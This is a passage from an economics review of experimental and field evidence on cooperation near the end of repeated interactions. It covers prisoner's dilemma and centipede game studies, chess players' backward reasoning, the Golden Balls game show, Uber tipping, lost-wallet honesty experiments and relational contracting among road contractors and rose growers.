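A simpler way to remove strategy is to ensure that players never meet again. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, had 40 students at the University of Iowa play 20 single rounds, each with a different partner. They arranged the pairings so that no player's choice could affect that player's later partners, even through other people. Another 30 students played ten single rounds for practice and then two matches of ten rounds. The payoffs, with g = 0.44 and ℓ = 0.78, made defection less tempting than in most experiments.

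In the single rounds between strangers, students cooperated 38 percent of the time in the first half of the session and 22 percent in the second. In the repeated matches, they cooperated 52 percent of the time in the first match and 57 percent in the second, at least 30 points above the second-half rate in the single rounds. In the last round of the repeated matches, 14 of 60 choices were cooperative, or 23 percent. That is almost the same as the 22 percent among strangers, as we would expect if repetition had added only strategic cooperation and the last round removed it.

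But repetition can also lead people who are not strategic to cooperate, because a longer match offers a conditional cooperator more for the same initial risk. Some of the added 30 points may therefore come from conditional cooperators who were too cautious to cooperate in a single round with a stranger. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this but show that such players cannot account for the whole increase. Without selfish imitators, only pairs of altruists would cooperate after the first round, so a rate above 50 percent would require more than 70 percent of players to be altruists. With that many altruists, selfish players would gain by imitating them, because with these payoffs imitation becomes profitable when about 8 percent of players are altruists.

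The number of altruists is harder to estimate. Cooper and colleagues counted a player as an altruist if she cooperated in more than half of her last ten single rounds. Five of the 40 players (12.5 percent) did, and only one of them cooperated in all ten. This count leaves out any conditional cooperator who noticed that most strangers defected and began defecting too. Single rounds are therefore hard to interpret for the same reason as last rounds, unless one player can see the other's move.

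The results fit poorly with the precise predictions of Kreps and colleagues. In the equilibrium that Cooper and colleagues calculated, cooperation starts at almost 70 percent and falls below 10 percent by round 5, because selfish players must stop cooperating early for the remaining cooperators to become credible. Actual cooperation stayed above 50 percent through round 9, and only 3 of the 30 pairs played in a way the theory allows. However, these students were playing their first or second match, and beginners in other experiments also made moves that fit no simple strategy.

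### Changing the odds of meeting a cooperator

Kreps and colleagues explained cooperation by a small chance that the partner plays tit for tat. Andreoni and Miller varied that chance in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993). Subjects had a 50 percent chance of facing a computer that played tit for tat in one treatment and a 0.1 percent chance in another. In a third, they faced only each other. These three groups each played 20 matches of ten rounds, and a fourth group played 200 single rounds with strangers.

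According to the review by Embrey and colleagues, cooperation was highest when the computer was a likely partner and lowest among the strangers. The other two treatments fell in between and did not differ statistically significantly from each other. By the end of the session, more than 60 percent of subjects in each of the three repeated treatments cooperated in round 1, more than half still did after six rounds, and fewer than 10 percent did in round 10.

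Subjects cooperated more when their partner might well be a computer, even though they had less reason to care about such a partner. This is good evidence that their cooperation was strategic. The timing also fits a strategic explanation. The payoffs gave g = 1.67 and ℓ = 1.33, so if half of all partners play tit for tat and everyone else is selfish, the formula (g + ℓ)(1 − p)/p from the theory of types implies that unraveling stops about three rounds before the end.

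The treatment with the unlikely computer shows what subjects believed about each other. A selfish player gains by cooperating through round 9, instead of defecting throughout, only if she thinks that at least 13 percent of her partners are conditional cooperators. The computer appeared in only one of every thousand matches, so the subjects who cooperated must have expected cooperation from other people, unless they misunderstood the game. That expectation was apparently realistic, since Andreoni and Miller found that people's reputations for cooperating were "well-deserved" and that some strangers were still cooperating after 200 single rounds. They concluded that subjects arrived with a natural tendency to cooperate, which they call "homemade altruism".

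The same reasoning applies to employment, where a firm cannot enforce effort. Suppose effort is worth 10 to the firm and costs the worker 2, and the firm can offer a bonus of 4 in advance. In the last round, a fair-minded worker repays the bonus with effort and a selfish one keeps it. The firm therefore offers the bonus only if at least 40 percent of workers are fair-minded. If they are, a selfish worker also works in the round before, because shirking would save her 2 but lose her the next round's bonus of 4. Everyone then works until the last round, when only the fair-minded workers do. Both kinds of worker may have been present in the 15-round labor market of Brown and colleagues, where longer-serving workers tried harder even in the last round.

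This account depends on firms or partners being unsure whom they are dealing with. Cox and colleagues (2015), whose experiment Embrey and colleagues also summarize, tried to remove that uncertainty by showing first movers how their partners had behaved in an earlier repeated game. Cooperation rose, although it should have fallen once selfish partners could be recognized if it rested only on doubt about the partner's type. Seeing a good record may have reassured some first movers more than seeing a bad one discouraged others, but the rise is still hard to reconcile with a theory in which players reason correctly about selfish partners.

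A record of cooperation is more informative when the person had no strategic reason to build it. In *You always meet twice*, pairs played a trust game, in which one player sends money and the other decides how much to return. Some players knew they would play twice, while others did not expect the second game. Players anticipated that partners who expected another game would be more cooperative. They also rewarded reciprocity from partners who had not expected another game. People therefore seem to distinguish a kind partner from one who cooperates only to benefit in the next round.

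### Partners without feelings

Some players may cooperate in the last round because they misunderstand the game, and most of them would look kind in the experiments with human partners. Having people play against a computer helps separate confusion from kindness, because they have no reason to care about a computer's feelings or earnings. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, did this and told players exactly what the computer would do. It played grim trigger, cooperating until the person defected and then defecting in every later round.

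Duffy and colleagues used a game with no fixed end. After each round it continues with a known probability, which they varied between matches. With their payoffs, a person who wants to earn the most should cooperate in every round if that probability is above one half and defect in every round if it is below. The results therefore show how well people follow their own interest when they know everything about their partner, but not how they behave in a round they know to be the last.

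Strategy was enough to produce a lot of cooperation, so no norm toward the partner is needed to explain it. When the game had a 70 percent chance of continuing, 76 percent of students in the main laboratory group and 74 percent of a group recruited online cooperated in the first round.

When the chance of continuing was only 10 percent, 10 percent of the students and 26 percent of the online group still cooperated in the first round. Doing so lost them money and benefited nobody. In Reuben and Suetens's experiment, 21 percent of second movers returned cooperation in the last round, which falls between these two figures. The comparison is rough, because the payoffs differed and a small chance of another round remained. Yet it suggests that some of the cooperation other experimenters attribute to kindness comes from mistakes, or from habits people bring from longer relationships.

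Other mistakes were common. Between 40 and 54 percent of people in the three groups cooperated at least once after they had defected, although the computer would never cooperate again in that match. Only 1 to 3 percent made the best choice in every round of every match.

Duffy and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that many people began by cooperating and then defected in a round they apparently guessed would be the last. They had no basis for the guess, since the chance of continuing never changed within a match, and a wrong guess ended cooperation for good. This "end-timing" became more common with experience. Some people seem to look for a last round in which to defect even when no last round is announced. With human partners, fear that the partner was about to defect might have explained the same move, but these people knew that the computer they were playing would not defect first.

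### What players expect of each other

If players defect because they expect their partners to defect, it matters whether those expectations are right. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024) asked people during repeated prisoner's dilemmas how likely their partner was to cooperate, and the answers were generally accurate. People also expected partners to behave differently over time depending on whether the match had a fixed end, and an earlier version of the paper reports that the same history of play led to different beliefs in the two kinds of match. So players foresee endgame defection rather than simply projecting the last few rounds forward.

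In matches with a fixed end, Aoyagi and colleagues found that players were too optimistic in the late rounds about whether their partners would cooperate. Even slight optimism can delay defection. In round 9 of a ten-round match with g = ℓ = 1, a selfish player who defects gains 1 if her partner cooperates and avoids losing 1 if he does not. If she waits, she can collect 2 by defecting in round 10, provided that he is still cooperating. She will therefore wait if she thinks the chance that he will cooperate in both rounds is above one half. If the true chance is 45 percent and she believes it is 55, she will wait a round longer than she should.

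People also overestimated how many others used their own strategy and, in the words of the 2021 version, underestimated how many used "less cooperative strategies". Most had chosen strategies that were sensible given their beliefs. This makes it harder to infer a motive from late defection or late cooperation. A conditional cooperator who assumes that others resemble her will cooperate in round 10 and perhaps regret it, while one with accurate beliefs may defect and look selfish. Such optimism cannot easily explain the resilient cooperators whom Mao and colleagues observed for a month, because those players saw how others behaved in hundreds of matches and still did not defect first.

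### The mix of motives

In these experiments, strategy accounts for most of the cooperation before the last round. Players cooperate more when they will meet again, when they learn that the end has not come yet, and when they are more likely to be paired with a machine that rewards cooperation. Further support comes from Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, who, as Reuben and Suetens note, found no correlation between using cooperative strategies in a repeated game and sharing money with a stranger who could do nothing in return.

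The strategic players still depend on conditional cooperators, because imitating them is profitable only if there are enough of them. The threshold is about 8 percent of players in the ten-round games of Cooper and colleagues, and about 13 percent in those of Andreoni and Miller. A norm that few people hold can therefore delay defection by many who don't hold it, though it won't stop them from defecting in the end.

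Estimates of the share of people who hold the norm range from 12.5 percent in the single rounds of Cooper and colleagues to 38 percent in the month-long experiment of Mao and colleagues. The size of the temptation, g, does not explain the range, because it was lower in the experiment with the lower estimate. A more likely reason is that players in the two experiments could learn different amounts about their partners. Those in a single round had to guess how a stranger would play, whereas those in the longer experiment had usually seen eight or nine rounds of cooperation before they were tempted to defect.

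All these estimates concern small sums. In the experiment by Cooper and colleagues, a player who cooperated with a cooperator gave up 200 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery for one dollar, an average loss of 20 cents. If inequality aversion keeps players from defecting, it should still do so when the stakes are multiplied, but if people are merely willing to spend a few cents to feel decent, the restraint should disappear. None of these experiments raised the stakes enough to distinguish the two explanations.

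Nearly all the subjects were university students, and it is unclear which way that biases the results. The online group that played against the computer cooperated more than the students when the chance of another round was low, so people in a wider sample may cooperate more in the last round without being kinder. To separate kindness from other reasons for cooperating, an experimenter would need to have the same people respond to a cooperative move in a known last round, sometimes from a person and sometimes from a machine.

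## Experiments on depth of reasoning

A player who defects in round 10 but not in round 9 may have decided that round 9 was too early, or she may not have thought about the end until she reached it. Her moves in a prisoner's dilemma look the same either way. Experimenters have therefore looked for games that show more directly how far back from the end people reason.

### A pot that doubles

Most of this research uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass, and the pot grows with each pass. In the usual experimental version, each pass doubles the pot, and whoever stops takes four-fifths of it. The table gives the payoffs in dollars for a six-move game.

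| Move | Who chooses | First player's payoff if the game stops here | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First player | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | Second player | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | First player | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | Second player | 8 | 32 |
| 5 | First player | 64 | 16 |
| 6 | Second player | 32 | 128 |
| Nobody stops | | 256 | 64 |

By backward induction, the second player stops at move 6 to get $128 instead of $64. Reasoning back from there, the first player stops at move 1, and the two share $5 instead of the $320 they would share if neither stopped.

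McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, ran the first such experiment, with college students. Their standard four-move game used the payoffs of the first four moves above, divided by ten, and ended with $6.40 and $1.60 if nobody stopped. According to EconPort's *The Centipede Game*, the first player stopped immediately in 7 percent of the four-move games, 1 percent of the six-move games and 15 percent of the games with higher payoffs. Engineering & Science's *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994) reports that only one of the 138 subjects stopped at every opportunity. Games late in a session tended to end sooner, because players whose partners had stopped before them learned to stop earlier.

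A player who passes may still have reasoned backward. By passing at move 1, the first player gives up a sure $4. He gets $2 if his partner then stops, but can take $16 if she passes, so passing pays on average if he thinks she has more than a one in seven chance of passing. Because the payoffs keep doubling, this threshold is the same at every move except the last. McKelvey and Palfrey proposed that players pass because they think their partner might be an altruist, much as Kreps and colleagues had explained cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

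McKelvey, Palfrey and Mark Fey then tested this explanation with a pot that did not grow. The two shares started equal, and each pass moved a quarter of the smaller share into the larger one. An altruist has no reason to pass in this game, because stopping at once gives both players the same amount and passing adds nothing to the total. A selfish player should pass only if he thinks his partner is at least 36 percent likely to pass too. More than half of the games still went beyond the first move, although all ended early.

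Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey concluded that people make mistakes, especially when the mistakes lose them little money, and expect others to make them too. Their model, called quantal response equilibrium, fitted both sets of experiments without assuming that any players were altruists. The experiment with the constant pot is good evidence that reasoning errors matter, because it removes the most obvious altruistic reason for passing. But some players who passed may have reasoned well and hoped to profit from a partner who reasoned badly.

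### Two experiments with chess players

If poor reasoning keeps people from stopping, chess players should stop earlier than students, because they practice thinking ahead. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, had highly ranked players play the six-move game once at chess tournaments, and 69 percent of first players stopped immediately. *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020) breaks down their 211 games by chess title. All 26 Grandmasters and 22 of 29 International Masters stopped at move 1, compared with 7.5 percent of students.

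In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) repeated the field experiment with 206 players at two American tournaments and found almost the reverse. The first player stopped immediately in 4 of 102 games, and none of the 16 Grandmasters who moved first did. The share of players who stopped on reaching a given move rose from 10 percent at move 2 to 35 percent at move 4 and 63 percent at move 6.

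Levitt and colleagues had the same people play a game that tests backward reasoning with almost no role for trust or generosity. Two players take turns adding a whole number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever brings it to exactly 100 wins $10. A player who reaches 90 is sure to win, because her opponent can only bring the total to between 91 and 99. The same reasoning makes 80 a winning total, then 70, and so on back to 10, so the second player can always win. In another version, players add a number from 1 to 10. The winning totals are then 89, 78, 67 and so on back to 1, so the first player can always win by starting with 1.

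In the first version, 57 percent of pairs included a player who reached 10 and made every winning move after that. In the second, only 13 percent included a player who started with 1 and did the same. The round numbers probably helped players in the first version. Levitt and colleagues also point out that this puzzle is somewhat easier than backward induction in general, because a player needs to think only about her own moves.

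Fifteen players took every chance to make a winning move in both versions. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and none stopped at move 1. With only ten people, a true stopping rate of about 25 percent could still produce no stops, but a rate of 69 percent almost certainly could not. Over the whole centipede game, all 15 players together stopped at 5 of their 32 opportunities (16 percent), and the 87 players who did worst at the puzzle stopped at 28 of 184 (15 percent).

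So an inability to reason backward does not explain why these players passed. They had good reason to pass, because their partners usually did too. First players who passed at move 1 earned $44.85 on average, compared with the $4 they could have taken.

Seven of the 19 players who reached move 6 passed, giving up $64 each, and two of the seven were among the perfect puzzle solvers. Neither their expectations of their partners nor a dislike of unequal earnings can explain this. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a second player never prefers to pass at move 6, because she would end up $192 behind instead of $96 ahead. Those who passed may have wanted to repay their partners' trust, or to give them an extra $224.

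#### Why the results differ

The two field experiments used the same payoffs, and each player played the centipede game only once. In *Checkmate*, players also faced the same partner in the two puzzle games, but this is unlikely to explain the gap. Among pairs who played the centipede game before the puzzles, without knowing that other games would follow, only 2 percent stopped immediately.

Players' knowledge of their partners may matter more. Palacios-Huerta and Volij's subjects knew they were facing another chess player, whereas Levitt and colleagues think their own subjects probably assumed it. Tournament customs may also have differed. Levitt and colleagues heard that chess players sometimes agree in advance to a draw or to share the prize money. One Grandmaster who passed to the end explained, "this man is my friend. I can trust him. I will continue."

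A laboratory experiment by Palacios-Huerta and Volij gives better evidence on beliefs. Their working paper, *Field Centipedes*, reports that immediate stopping was ten times as common when students played against chess players as when they played against other students. Facing a chess player does not make a student better at reasoning backward, so the change probably came from what the students expected their partners to do. Chess players who faced each other for ten games soon reached the backward induction outcome.

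Even in the field experiment where most players stopped, those who did may have been too pessimistic. Eleven of the International and Federation Masters passed at move 1. Eight of their partners then stopped, but three passed and let the first player take $16. The eleven therefore averaged about $5.80, more than the $4 they would have received by stopping. With so few games this could be luck, but it is a reason not to treat immediate stopping as proof of better reasoning.

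### Levels of reasoning

Level-k models describe players who reason through only a few steps. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player gives the best reply to a level-0 partner, a level-2 player gives the best reply to a level-1 partner, and so on. In the six-move game, a level-1 first player never stops, because passing is worthwhile for him if his partner passes more than one time in seven, and a random partner passes half the time. A level-1 second player stops only at move 6. The table shows the choices at higher levels, derived in the same way.

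| Level | First player stops at | Second player stops at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | Move 6 |
| 2 | Move 5 | Move 6 |
| 3 | Move 5 | Move 4 |
| 4 | Move 3 | Move 4 |
| 5 | Move 3 | Move 2 |
| 6 | Move 1 | Move 2 |

The first player stops immediately only at level 6. In Levitt and colleagues' experiment, 64 of the 102 games ended at moves 4 to 6, where players of levels 1 to 3 would stop. Levitt and colleagues cite Toshiji Kawagoe and Hirokazu Takizawa, who found that level-k models predict individual play in centipede games well.

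The fit is poor at the last move, move 6, where only a level-0 player should pass. Seven of the 19 players who reached it passed. Level-0 players choose at random and pass half the time, so about three-quarters of the 19 would have to be level-0 to explain this, and that is hard to believe of tournament chess players.

A player's level also depends on what she expects of her partner, not just on her ability. Someone who could reason through six steps will stop at move 5 or 6 if she expects her partner to reason through only one. Reasoning further can also lower a player's earnings. Of the 46 first players who reached move 5 in *Checkmate*, 27 stopped and took $64. Given how often second players passed at move 6, those 27 would have earned about $114 on average by passing.

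*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) studies another shortcut, in which a player groups several of her partner's moves together and assumes he behaves the same way at all of them. Second players in *Checkmate* passed 75 percent of the time overall but only 37 percent at move 6, so a first player who relied on the overall rate would greatly overestimate how often her partner passes near the end. The paper shows in theory that people who reason this way can coexist indefinitely with people who reason correctly, even when those who earn more become more common.

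### How the experimenter asks

An experimenter can let players move in turn, which is the direct method, or ask them for a plan in advance. Under the reduced strategy method, a player names the move at which she would stop. Under the full strategy method, she chooses whether to stop or pass at each of her moves, including those after she would have ended the game. Backward induction predicts an immediate stop under all three methods.

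Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, had the same people play six centipede games under each method. In all six games, subjects stopped later when they only had to name a stopping point. The full strategy method gave a significantly different result from the direct method in only one game.

Hu and colleagues explain this with a version of level-k reasoning in which each player expects opponents to be a mixture of all the lower levels. Suppose a player has three moves. If a level-0 player decides at random at each move (the direct method), she passes at her first move half the time. If she instead picks at random from four plans (stop at the first, second or third move, or never), she passes at her first move three-quarters of the time. Other players therefore expect a longer game and wait longer before stopping. In the full method, a plan specifies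 a choice for every move, even those after a stop. Half of the eight plans begin with a pass, so this method should give the same result as the direct method.

This theory predicted the direction of the differences correctly, but it explained their relative sizes only after Hu and colleagues added random errors. Jordi Brandts and Gary Charness had earlier surveyed 29 experiments, on many kinds of games, that compared the direct method with some form of the strategy method. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference, and nine had mixed results.

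The choice of method can therefore make people look more or less patient than they are. This is probably less of a problem in Reuben and Suetens's prisoner's dilemma, because their second movers gave a separate answer for each situation they might face in a round, as in the full method.

### Teams that talk through their plans

John Kagel and Peter McGee (2016) compared individuals with two-person teams in finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Teammates had to discuss their choices, so the experimenters could read their reasoning. Teams cooperated less than individuals at first but soon cooperated more.

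The discussions show that teams fully expected defection near the end. They cooperated anyway because they saw how much both sides could earn before then, and expected their opponents to see it too. From one match to the next, teams usually moved their planned defection only one round earlier. This doesn't necessarily mean they could think only one step ahead, because the best reply to an opponent's planned defection is to defect one round earlier.

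### Fast reactions

The matched treatments of Embrey and colleagues suggested that the difficulty of solving long matches is not the main reason people cooperate in them. Friedman and Oprea provide another test, using four sets of payoffs in 60-second matches with either eight rounds or near-continuous time.

The table shows the median share of a match that pairs spent in mutual cooperation once they had some experience. The predictions come from the formula

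1 − √2 × (1 + g + ℓ) × τ,

where τ is the time a player needs to respond to a defection, as a fraction of the match. Negative values count as zero. With eight rounds, τ is 1/8. In continuous time, the median response took 0.62 seconds, so τ is about 0.01.

| g | ℓ | Eight rounds: predicted | Eight rounds: observed | Continuous: predicted | Continuous: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 59% | 75% | 97% | 93% |
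| 1.33 | 0.67 | 47% | 50% | 96% | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 90% | 91% |
| 4 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 87% | 81% |

All four eight-round games take the same number of steps to solve, yet median cooperation ranged from 75 percent to zero, so a fixed limit on how far ahead people can think does not explain that range.

The formula assumes that players accept slightly less than the highest possible payoff, as in Radner's epsilon-equilibrium, and that they spread their planned defections evenly over the last part of the match. Friedman and Oprea acknowledge that other assumptions would lead to different predictions. But the main reason the two kinds of match differ is how much a player could gain by defecting on a cooperator before her partner could respond. In the game with g = ℓ = 4, she gained 5 cents in an eight-round match, but only about 0.4 cents in continuous time.

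Early defection also earns less when the partner responds quickly. Suppose the partner cooperates until he sees a defection and then defects for good. A player who defects gains g during his response time, then loses 1 for each further period of that length. She therefore earns less than if she had never defected, unless she waits until the last (1 + g) response times. With g = 4, these are the last five of the eight rounds, or 37.5 seconds, but only about the last 3 seconds in continuous time.

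Players in continuous time behaved much as this calculation suggests. In nearly half of cases, the player never broke off mutual cooperation. Those who did usually ended it for the last time with about 2.5 seconds left. When someone defected before the last ten seconds, the pair returned to cooperation 85 percent of the time.

Maria Bigoni and colleagues (2015) compared matches with known and random endings in near-continuous time. They found at least as much cooperation when players knew when the match would end, although standard theory allows cooperation only when the ending is random. Cooperation under a known ending began high and collapsed just before the end. As players gained experience, they learned to defect later, whereas unraveling would have made them defect earlier. Inexperience therefore cannot explain their late defection.

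### How much limited reasoning explains

People seem to see only a step or two ahead in an unfamiliar game. In the second version of the race to 100, about three-quarters of the chess players who still had a chance to solve the game at 89 did so, but only a fifth of those who had a chance at 78 did. If skilled players reason back only this far, few students will work back through ten rounds before their first match. Limited reasoning is therefore a good explanation for why beginners do not defect from round 1.

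Limited foresight explains much less of what experienced players do. They have seen many endings, and each new step requires them only to defect one round before their last partner did. The size of the temptation and the speed of the partner's response matter more for these players. Limited foresight also cannot explain cooperation at the last move, where nobody needs to look ahead.

Players' doubts about how well others reason may matter more than limits in their own reasoning. If a perfect reasoner had joined the games in *Checkmate* and known how the others played, she would have passed at every move except the last. She would have stopped at the start only if she thought the chance of her partner stopping at the next move was more than six in seven.

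## Field evidence from final choices and ending relationships

People who cooperated in the last round of a laboratory prisoner's dilemma usually gave up less than a dollar. Few universities could afford to repeat the experiment with a year's salary at stake, but a television show did something similar.

### Split or steal

The game show *Golden Balls* ran on British television from 2007 to 2009. At the end of each episode, two contestants who had never met before the show played for a jackpot. Each secretly chose to split or steal it. If both chose to split, they got half each. If only one chose to steal, that player got everything, and if both did, neither got anything. They could talk before choosing, but any promises they made weren't binding.

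In *Split or Steal?*, van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) analyzed the choices of 574 finalists, 52.8 percent of whom chose to split. Both players split in 31 percent of episodes, only one stole in 44 percent, and both stole in 25 percent.

The average jackpot was £13,416 (more than $20,000). The median was £4,300, about eleven weeks' pay for the median British worker, and a fifth of the finalists played for more than a median annual salary. Stealing from a partner who splits doubles a player's winnings, so g is 1 in the notation of the laboratory games, and a finalist who shared the median jackpot gave up another £2,150. A player whose partner steals gets nothing either way, so ℓ is 0.

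Finalists split 73.4 percent of the time when the jackpot was £500 or less, and the rate fell to about 45 percent as the jackpot grew. Above £1,500, van den Assem and colleagues could not detect any further decline, although some jackpots ran to tens of thousands of pounds.

A willingness to give up a fixed sum to feel decent could explain why the share of finalists who split fell from 73 to 45 percent as jackpots grew, but not why it then leveled off. If that were the only motive, hardly anyone would have split the largest jackpots. The 45 percent is also above laboratory estimates of the share of people who follow a norm, which range from 12.5 to 38 percent. However, some finalists may have split for other reasons. Because ℓ is 0, a player who felt sure that the other would steal could look generous without losing any money.

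Finalists split the "small" jackpots at a high rate, even though these were large by laboratory standards. Van den Assem and colleagues call this a "big peanuts" effect. Before chance determined the actual jackpot, the host announced the largest one still possible. In the early episodes, doubling that figure made finalists over 12 percentage points more likely to split a jackpot of a given size. The effect faded once contestants could watch the show and learn what sums to expect. So people seem to judge a temptation partly by comparing it with what they might have been playing for.

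Fehr and Schmidt's theory of inequality aversion allows for a plateau, since multiplying all the payoffs leaves its threshold unchanged, but it predicts much less splitting than occurred. A fair-minded finalist with α = 1 and β = 0.6 slightly prefers sharing the jackpot to stealing it from someone who splits, but she strongly dislikes going home with nothing while her partner takes everything. She should therefore split only if she thinks there is at least a ten-in-eleven chance that the other player will too, whereas the actual chance was about one in two.

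Finalists did not seem to base their choices on estimates of what their opponent would do. About half explicitly promised to split, and they were 31 percentage points more likely to split than those who made no such promise. A conditional cooperator should have responded to such a reliable signal, yet a promise did not make the other player more likely to split, and may have made it slightly less likely. Finalists did respond to past unkindness, so Van den Assem and colleagues think that they probably could not or did not predict each other's choices. Those whose opponent had voted to remove them earlier in the show were about 21 points less likely to split, although there were only 28 such finalists. Earlier lies by the opponent made no detectable difference.

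Millions of viewers saw what each finalist did, so concern for reputation may explain some of the restraint. The audience could also have encouraged stealing, since a contestant may fear looking like a fool as much as looking like a thief. If stealing on television damaged a person's reputation by a fixed amount, the damage would deter people from stealing £500 but not £50,000, which again does not fit the plateau, though viewers may think worse of someone who steals more. Every final was public, so the data cannot separate the audience's influence from the finalists' own sense of fairness.

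Similar shows in the United States and the Netherlands had smaller prizes. Researchers found that cooperation hardly varied with the stakes in the American show and rose with them in the Dutch one.

### Choices that nobody watches

Tipping an Uber driver is a more private decision. The rider makes it in the app after the trip and will probably never meet the driver again, so a reputation for generosity has almost no value. In *The Drivers of Social Preferences*, Chandar, Gneezy and colleagues (2019) studied more than 40 million trips and found that riders tipped on just over 15 percent of them. Nearly 60 percent of riders never tipped, and only 1 percent always did.

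About four in ten riders therefore tipped at least once when they had no material reason to. Almost all of them also left some drivers without a tip. Theories that divide people into lasting types, such as selfish players and conditional cooperators, do not describe this behavior well, because the same person may follow a norm on one occasion and ignore it on the next.

People are much more honest with a stranger's wallet. In *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019), research assistants handed in 17,303 wallets at the front desks of banks, hotels, police stations and similar places in 40 countries. The assistant told an employee that he had found the wallet on the street and was in a hurry, then left. Each wallet was a transparent case containing a key, a grocery list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45.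 The researchers recorded whether anyone emailed the owner within 100 days.

Employees reported 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with money. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, Cohn and colleagues also tested wallets containing $94.15. The reporting rates there were 46 percent for wallets without money, 61 percent for those with the smaller sum and 72 percent for those with $94.15.

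Fear of getting caught does not seem to explain the increase. The effect of the money did not vary meaningfully with security cameras, bystanders or state law. Employees were not reporting the wallets and keeping the cash either, since the wallets the researchers collected still held more than 98 percent of the money.

Cohn and colleagues explain the result with a simple model in which a finder weighs the money and the trouble of contacting the owner against concern for the owner and reluctance to see herself as a thief. Raising the sum from $13.45 to $94.15 makes keeping the wallet worth about $81 more, so reporting can become more common only if, for many finders, the two moral motives together grow by more than that. Both motives seem to matter. Adding a key, which is useful only to the owner, raised reporting by 9.2 percentage points, and survey respondents said that failing to return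 a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money.

Few people expected this. Members of the public predicted that Americans would report 73 percent of empty wallets but only 55 percent of those with the larger sum, and academic economists predicted a slight decline. Players who misjudge their partners in the same way would overestimate how much defection high stakes cause, and might defect first to protect themselves.

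The reporting rates are less reliable as a measure of how honest people in different countries are. In China, employees emailed the owners of only 7 percent of the wallets without money. FORRT's *Civic honesty around the globe*, a record of attempts to replicate the experiment, lists a 2023 study in China by Yang and colleagues. They found a similarly low email rate but recovered many more of the wallets. Some employees had apparently kept them safe for the owner to collect.

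Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China*, put a code on each wallet that let the finder call the owner through WeChat, a messaging app that most people in China use far more than email. Finders reported 59.3 percent of 660 wallets in Shanghai and Beijing. The design differed in other ways too, so the increase can't be attributed to WeChat alone. Hung and colleagues also found in an online experiment that Chinese participants more often suspected a scam when a wallet held no money, which could be another reason people report fuller wallets more often.

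Riders tipped on about one trip in six, while desk employees in three countries reported nearly three-quarters of the wallets with the most money. A likely reason is that the money in a wallet clearly belongs to someone else, whereas a rider who doesn't tip keeps her own. *Golden Balls* falls in between, because neither finalist owns the jackpot and the rules allow stealing. Whether other people are watching cannot be the main reason, since riders and employees both had little to fear from exposure, and for both, the considerate choice took more effort than doing nothing. If ownership explains the difference, a norm should restrain a last defection most when the partner has an obvious claim to what the defector would take. A supplier might then hesitate to keep a deposit for goods she never sent, but not to put less care into her last delivery.

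### When future work runs out

Road contractors in California often rehire the same subcontractors, whereas finalists, riders and people who find wallets have no earlier relationship with the person they could take advantage of. Once a contractor has won a project, replacing a subcontractor is expensive, so the subcontractor can work slowly or demand more money. A contractor who expects this has to bid higher. But a subcontractor who hopes for more work has a reason to behave well, so the contractor can bid less.

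Gil and Marion (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Agreements and Relational Contracting*, tested whether past dealings between firms are enough to lower bids or whether the firms must also expect future work. The number of jobs two firms later do together is a poor measure of what they expected, because firms that work well together do more jobs. To measure expected future work, Gil and Marion therefore used the number of state road contracts coming up in the same district, which depends mainly on how many roads need work.

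An earlier version, *The Role of Repeated Interactions* (2009), describes the method in detail. It covers 5,120 auctions between 1996 and 2005, with 26,125 bids from 1,735 contractors. Gil and Marion gave the effect of past dealings on a bid the form

a + b × log(1 + f),

where f is the number of contracts due to come up in the district after the expected end of the current project. If no more work is coming, f is 0 and only a remains. Their estimate of a was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate of b was negative, so past dealings lowered bids more when more work was on the way.

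Contracts due within a year strengthened the effect of past dealings, but contracts one to two years away did not. This timing also fits, because firms know less about distant projects and probably care less about them. If busy districts simply had more aggressive bidders, the later contracts should have mattered too.

In the condition g > δqV, V comes from future contracts, and q is close to 1 because a contractor will almost certainly notice a subcontractor who causes delays. The result also counts against the idea that long cooperation alone makes partners loyal. Milchtaich and Weiss's model of acquired loyalty would predict that firms with a long shared history can trust each other even on their last job, but contractors did not bid as though they believed this.

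Gil and Marion could not observe contracts from California's local governments, which spent almost as much on highways as the state did. A subcontractor with no state work ahead may still have expected to work with the contractor again on a county road. That would make past dealings seem more useful at f = 0, so this gap cannot explain why past dealings appeared to have no effect. But Gil and Marion also missed some of the firms' past dealings, which makes any effect harder to detect.

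A more basic limitation is that the data contain bids, not the subcontractors' behavior. The bids suggest that contractors expected less from a subcontractor with no future work to protect. They may have been right, or too pessimistic about subcontractors who would have done the last job properly anyway.

### Roses in a crisis

Kenyan growers sell roses at auctions in the Netherlands and also directly to foreign buyers. Courts are unlikely to enforce the direct agreements. Auction prices peak around Valentine's Day, when a grower who has promised roses to a regular buyer could earn more by sending them to the auction.

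Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015), in *The Value of Relationships*, used this temptation to estimate how much the growers' relationships were worth. As Microeconomic Insights' *The value of international business relationships* explains, a relationship is only as valuable as the largest temptation it can withstand. Suppose a grower has promised her regular buyer 10,000 roses at 20 cents each and the auction price rises to 30 cents. If she still delivers them, she gives up $1,000, so the relationship must be worth at least that much to her, unless she has some other reason to keep her promise.

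Macchiavello and Morjaria found that relationships between buyers and growers became more valuable with age, and that this value limited how much they traded. If a buyer ordered too much, the grower would gain more by selling elsewhere than by preserving the relationship.

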